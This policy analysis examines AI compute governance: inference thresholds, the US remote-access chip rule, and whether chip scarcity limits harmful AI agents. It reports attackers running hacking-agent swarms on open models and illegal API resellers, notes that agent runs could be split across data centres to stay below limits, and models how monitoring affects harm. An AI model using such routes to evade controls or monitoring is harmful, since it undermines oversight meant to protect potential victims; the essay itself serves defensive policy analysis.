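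Ord also expects unequal access to AI. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the era of everyone having access to the same AI was over, and pointed to an OpenAI plan that cost ten times as much as the standard one. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes fits this prediction, since few others could have paid for 10,000 agents.

Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* agrees with Ord that training thresholds have a gap. But extra inference can't fully replace training, because it hardly helps with some tasks, such as the medical questions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A training threshold will still catch many of the most capable models, even if it misses some smaller ones that do well with a large inference budget.

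The protection that Ord expects from high running costs may also be short-lived. Epoch AI's objection to his essay on the costs of agents applies here too. If costs keep falling as fast as Epoch AI estimates, many more people will be able to afford a task in two years that only a large company can afford now. In February Ord wrote that scaling up inference would lower the importance of open-weight models, but in his more cautious October version he wrote that it would "somewhat lower" it.

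### Tracking large-scale inference

A government could try to extend training thresholds to inference, but it would have difficulty choosing the number. The successful Navier–Stokes group wrote about 130 billion output tokens. Even if the model used a trillion weights for every token, at the usual two calculations per weight, writing them took about

$$1.3 \times 10^{11} \times 2 \times 10^{12} = 2.6 \times 10^{23}$$

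calculations. That is a fortieth of the EU's training threshold. The input would add to the total, perhaps several times over, but one of the largest known agent runs would probably still fall below $10^{25}$.

A threshold for a company's total inference has the opposite problem. Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second in May. If its models used an average of 50 billion weights per token, and caching saved nothing, ordinary traffic would require more than $10^{25}$ calculations every day, so crossing the threshold would show only that Google has many users.

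Governments can more easily track the hardware and the people who rent it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. These disclosures would show how much computing power a site has, but not whether the site is training a model, answering questions or running agents. To find that out, a government would need information from the data centre about its customers.

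### The US rule on remote access

The United States began requiring such information on 19 November 2026. Its rule is meant to stop companies from China and certain other countries from getting around chip export controls by renting chips in a third country. The rule was written for national security, but any government that wanted to control access to inference would need a similar system.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA cites a calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

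The rule also applies to chips already in use. If a data centre starts renting its chips to a covered company above the limit, it needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already provided this service have 90 days to get a licence, or until 17 February 2027. Officials decide applications case by case.

Suppliers have to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns them. If a foreign data centre can't or won't answer, the government presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover a permitted customer that uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one.

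The new limit is broader than earlier US guidance because it counts computing power whether the customer uses it for training or inference. In May 2025, US officials warned cloud providers about training models for Chinese companies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The main exception to the new limit is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, and the supplier has to report those systems.

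Companies may still find the limit easier to avoid when running agents than when training models. The rule applies to the total computing power at one data centre, or at several that operate as a single pool. Training a large model usually requires chips to work closely together, but a company running thousands of separate agents could rent a smaller amount of computing power from each of ten unconnected data centres, and each might stay below the limit.

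The legal basis is also uncertain. The same agency had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The agency supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). China objects that the rule contradicts what the two countries' leaders had agreed, according to *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026).

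The rule determines who can rent the chips. Even if it works as intended, it doesn't make any particular agent safer, because a permitted customer can run its agents on the chips without monitoring.

### Whether scarcity protects

Scarce computing power limits how many agents can run, and fewer agents cause less harm if nothing else changes. In the earlier example, 10,000 agents take about 200 harmful actions a day, so 5,000 would take about 100. But some of the people who lose access will switch to another model. If a share $s$ of the displaced agents move to a model that causes $k$ times as much harm, the limit reduces total harm only when

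$$s \times k < 1$$

Suppose the original agents have a monitor that stops 80% of harmful actions and the replacement has none. The replacement then causes five times as much harm per agent, so the limit increases total harm if more than a fifth of the displaced agents switch to it.

Open models are the obvious replacement, and their developers have less control over them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that a developer can't ensure monitoring or ban users once anyone can download the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it.

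Attackers already use such models. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), concerns programs that run groups of hacking agents. Many of these programs were built for companies to test their own security. Attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). A reseller provides access to a model through its own accounts, so the model's developer may not know who the real user is, and banning one account may only send the attacker to another.

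The NCSC's report shows that limiting access to the best models leaves attackers with usable alternatives, especially since the weaknesses they exploit are not new. The report doesn't say that a shortage of computing power drove attackers to those alternatives. They may prefer them because they are cheap and nobody can ban them.

The evidence on how much attackers rely on open models is mixed. In September, RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) found that most documented criminal use still involved closed models. However, several of the cases it cites come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which can observe how people use their own models. No company can comparably monitor an open model running on someone else's computer, so the documented cases probably understate criminal use of open models.

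Open models are better at some tasks than others. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 competed well with leading closed models on structured hacking tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI found a larger gap between open and closed models on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, than on narrow tasks, although it had fewer network tests. Restricting the strongest models may therefore hinder long, difficult attacks but do little to prevent simple ones.

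A general shortage of chips would hardly affect the simple hacking programs. A security firm has found 10,848 services running them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. If each service ran ten agents with long contexts on a model the size of Kimi K2.6, all the agents would fit in the memory of about 37 of the 48,000 racks in Epoch AI's supply estimate. A shortage severe enough to price these attackers out would first stop much legitimate work, including that of defenders.

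Some attackers seem to be short of people rather than computing power. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* relays a Reuters report about a US company that tried to give in to hackers' demands and was told to wait until they had capacity. This is only one case, but a limit on chips would have made little difference to a group that already had more victims than it could handle.

Efficiency gains also weaken any fixed limit on hardware. Epoch AI's growth rates for agent capacity and peak calculating speed imply that each unit of calculating speed could do

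$$\frac{4.6}{2.6} \approx 1.8$$

times as much agent work as a year earlier. A government that fixed total calculating speed would have had to lower its limit by 43% over the year just to keep agent work constant. The US limit of 12 million units has the same weakness, because it is based on calculating speed and not on how many agents the chips can serve.

The gain from hardware may be smaller in future. Among newly sold chips, agent capacity is growing 3.3-fold and ordinary computing power about 2.5-fold, which suggests that agent capacity per unit of computing power is growing about 1.3-fold. But better models can weaken a limit on computing power faster than better chips can. The sevenfold saving that OpenAI reports for GPT-6.2 Sol came within a few months of GPT-6 Astra's release.

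Organisations can also limit an attacking agent themselves, whatever model it uses. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends restricting how many requests each account can make and slowing down new sign-ups, since an attacker can get around a limit on one account by opening more. The NCSC also recommends planting fake credentials where no legitimate user would look. An agent that tries to use them reveals itself and wastes some of its time and attempts.
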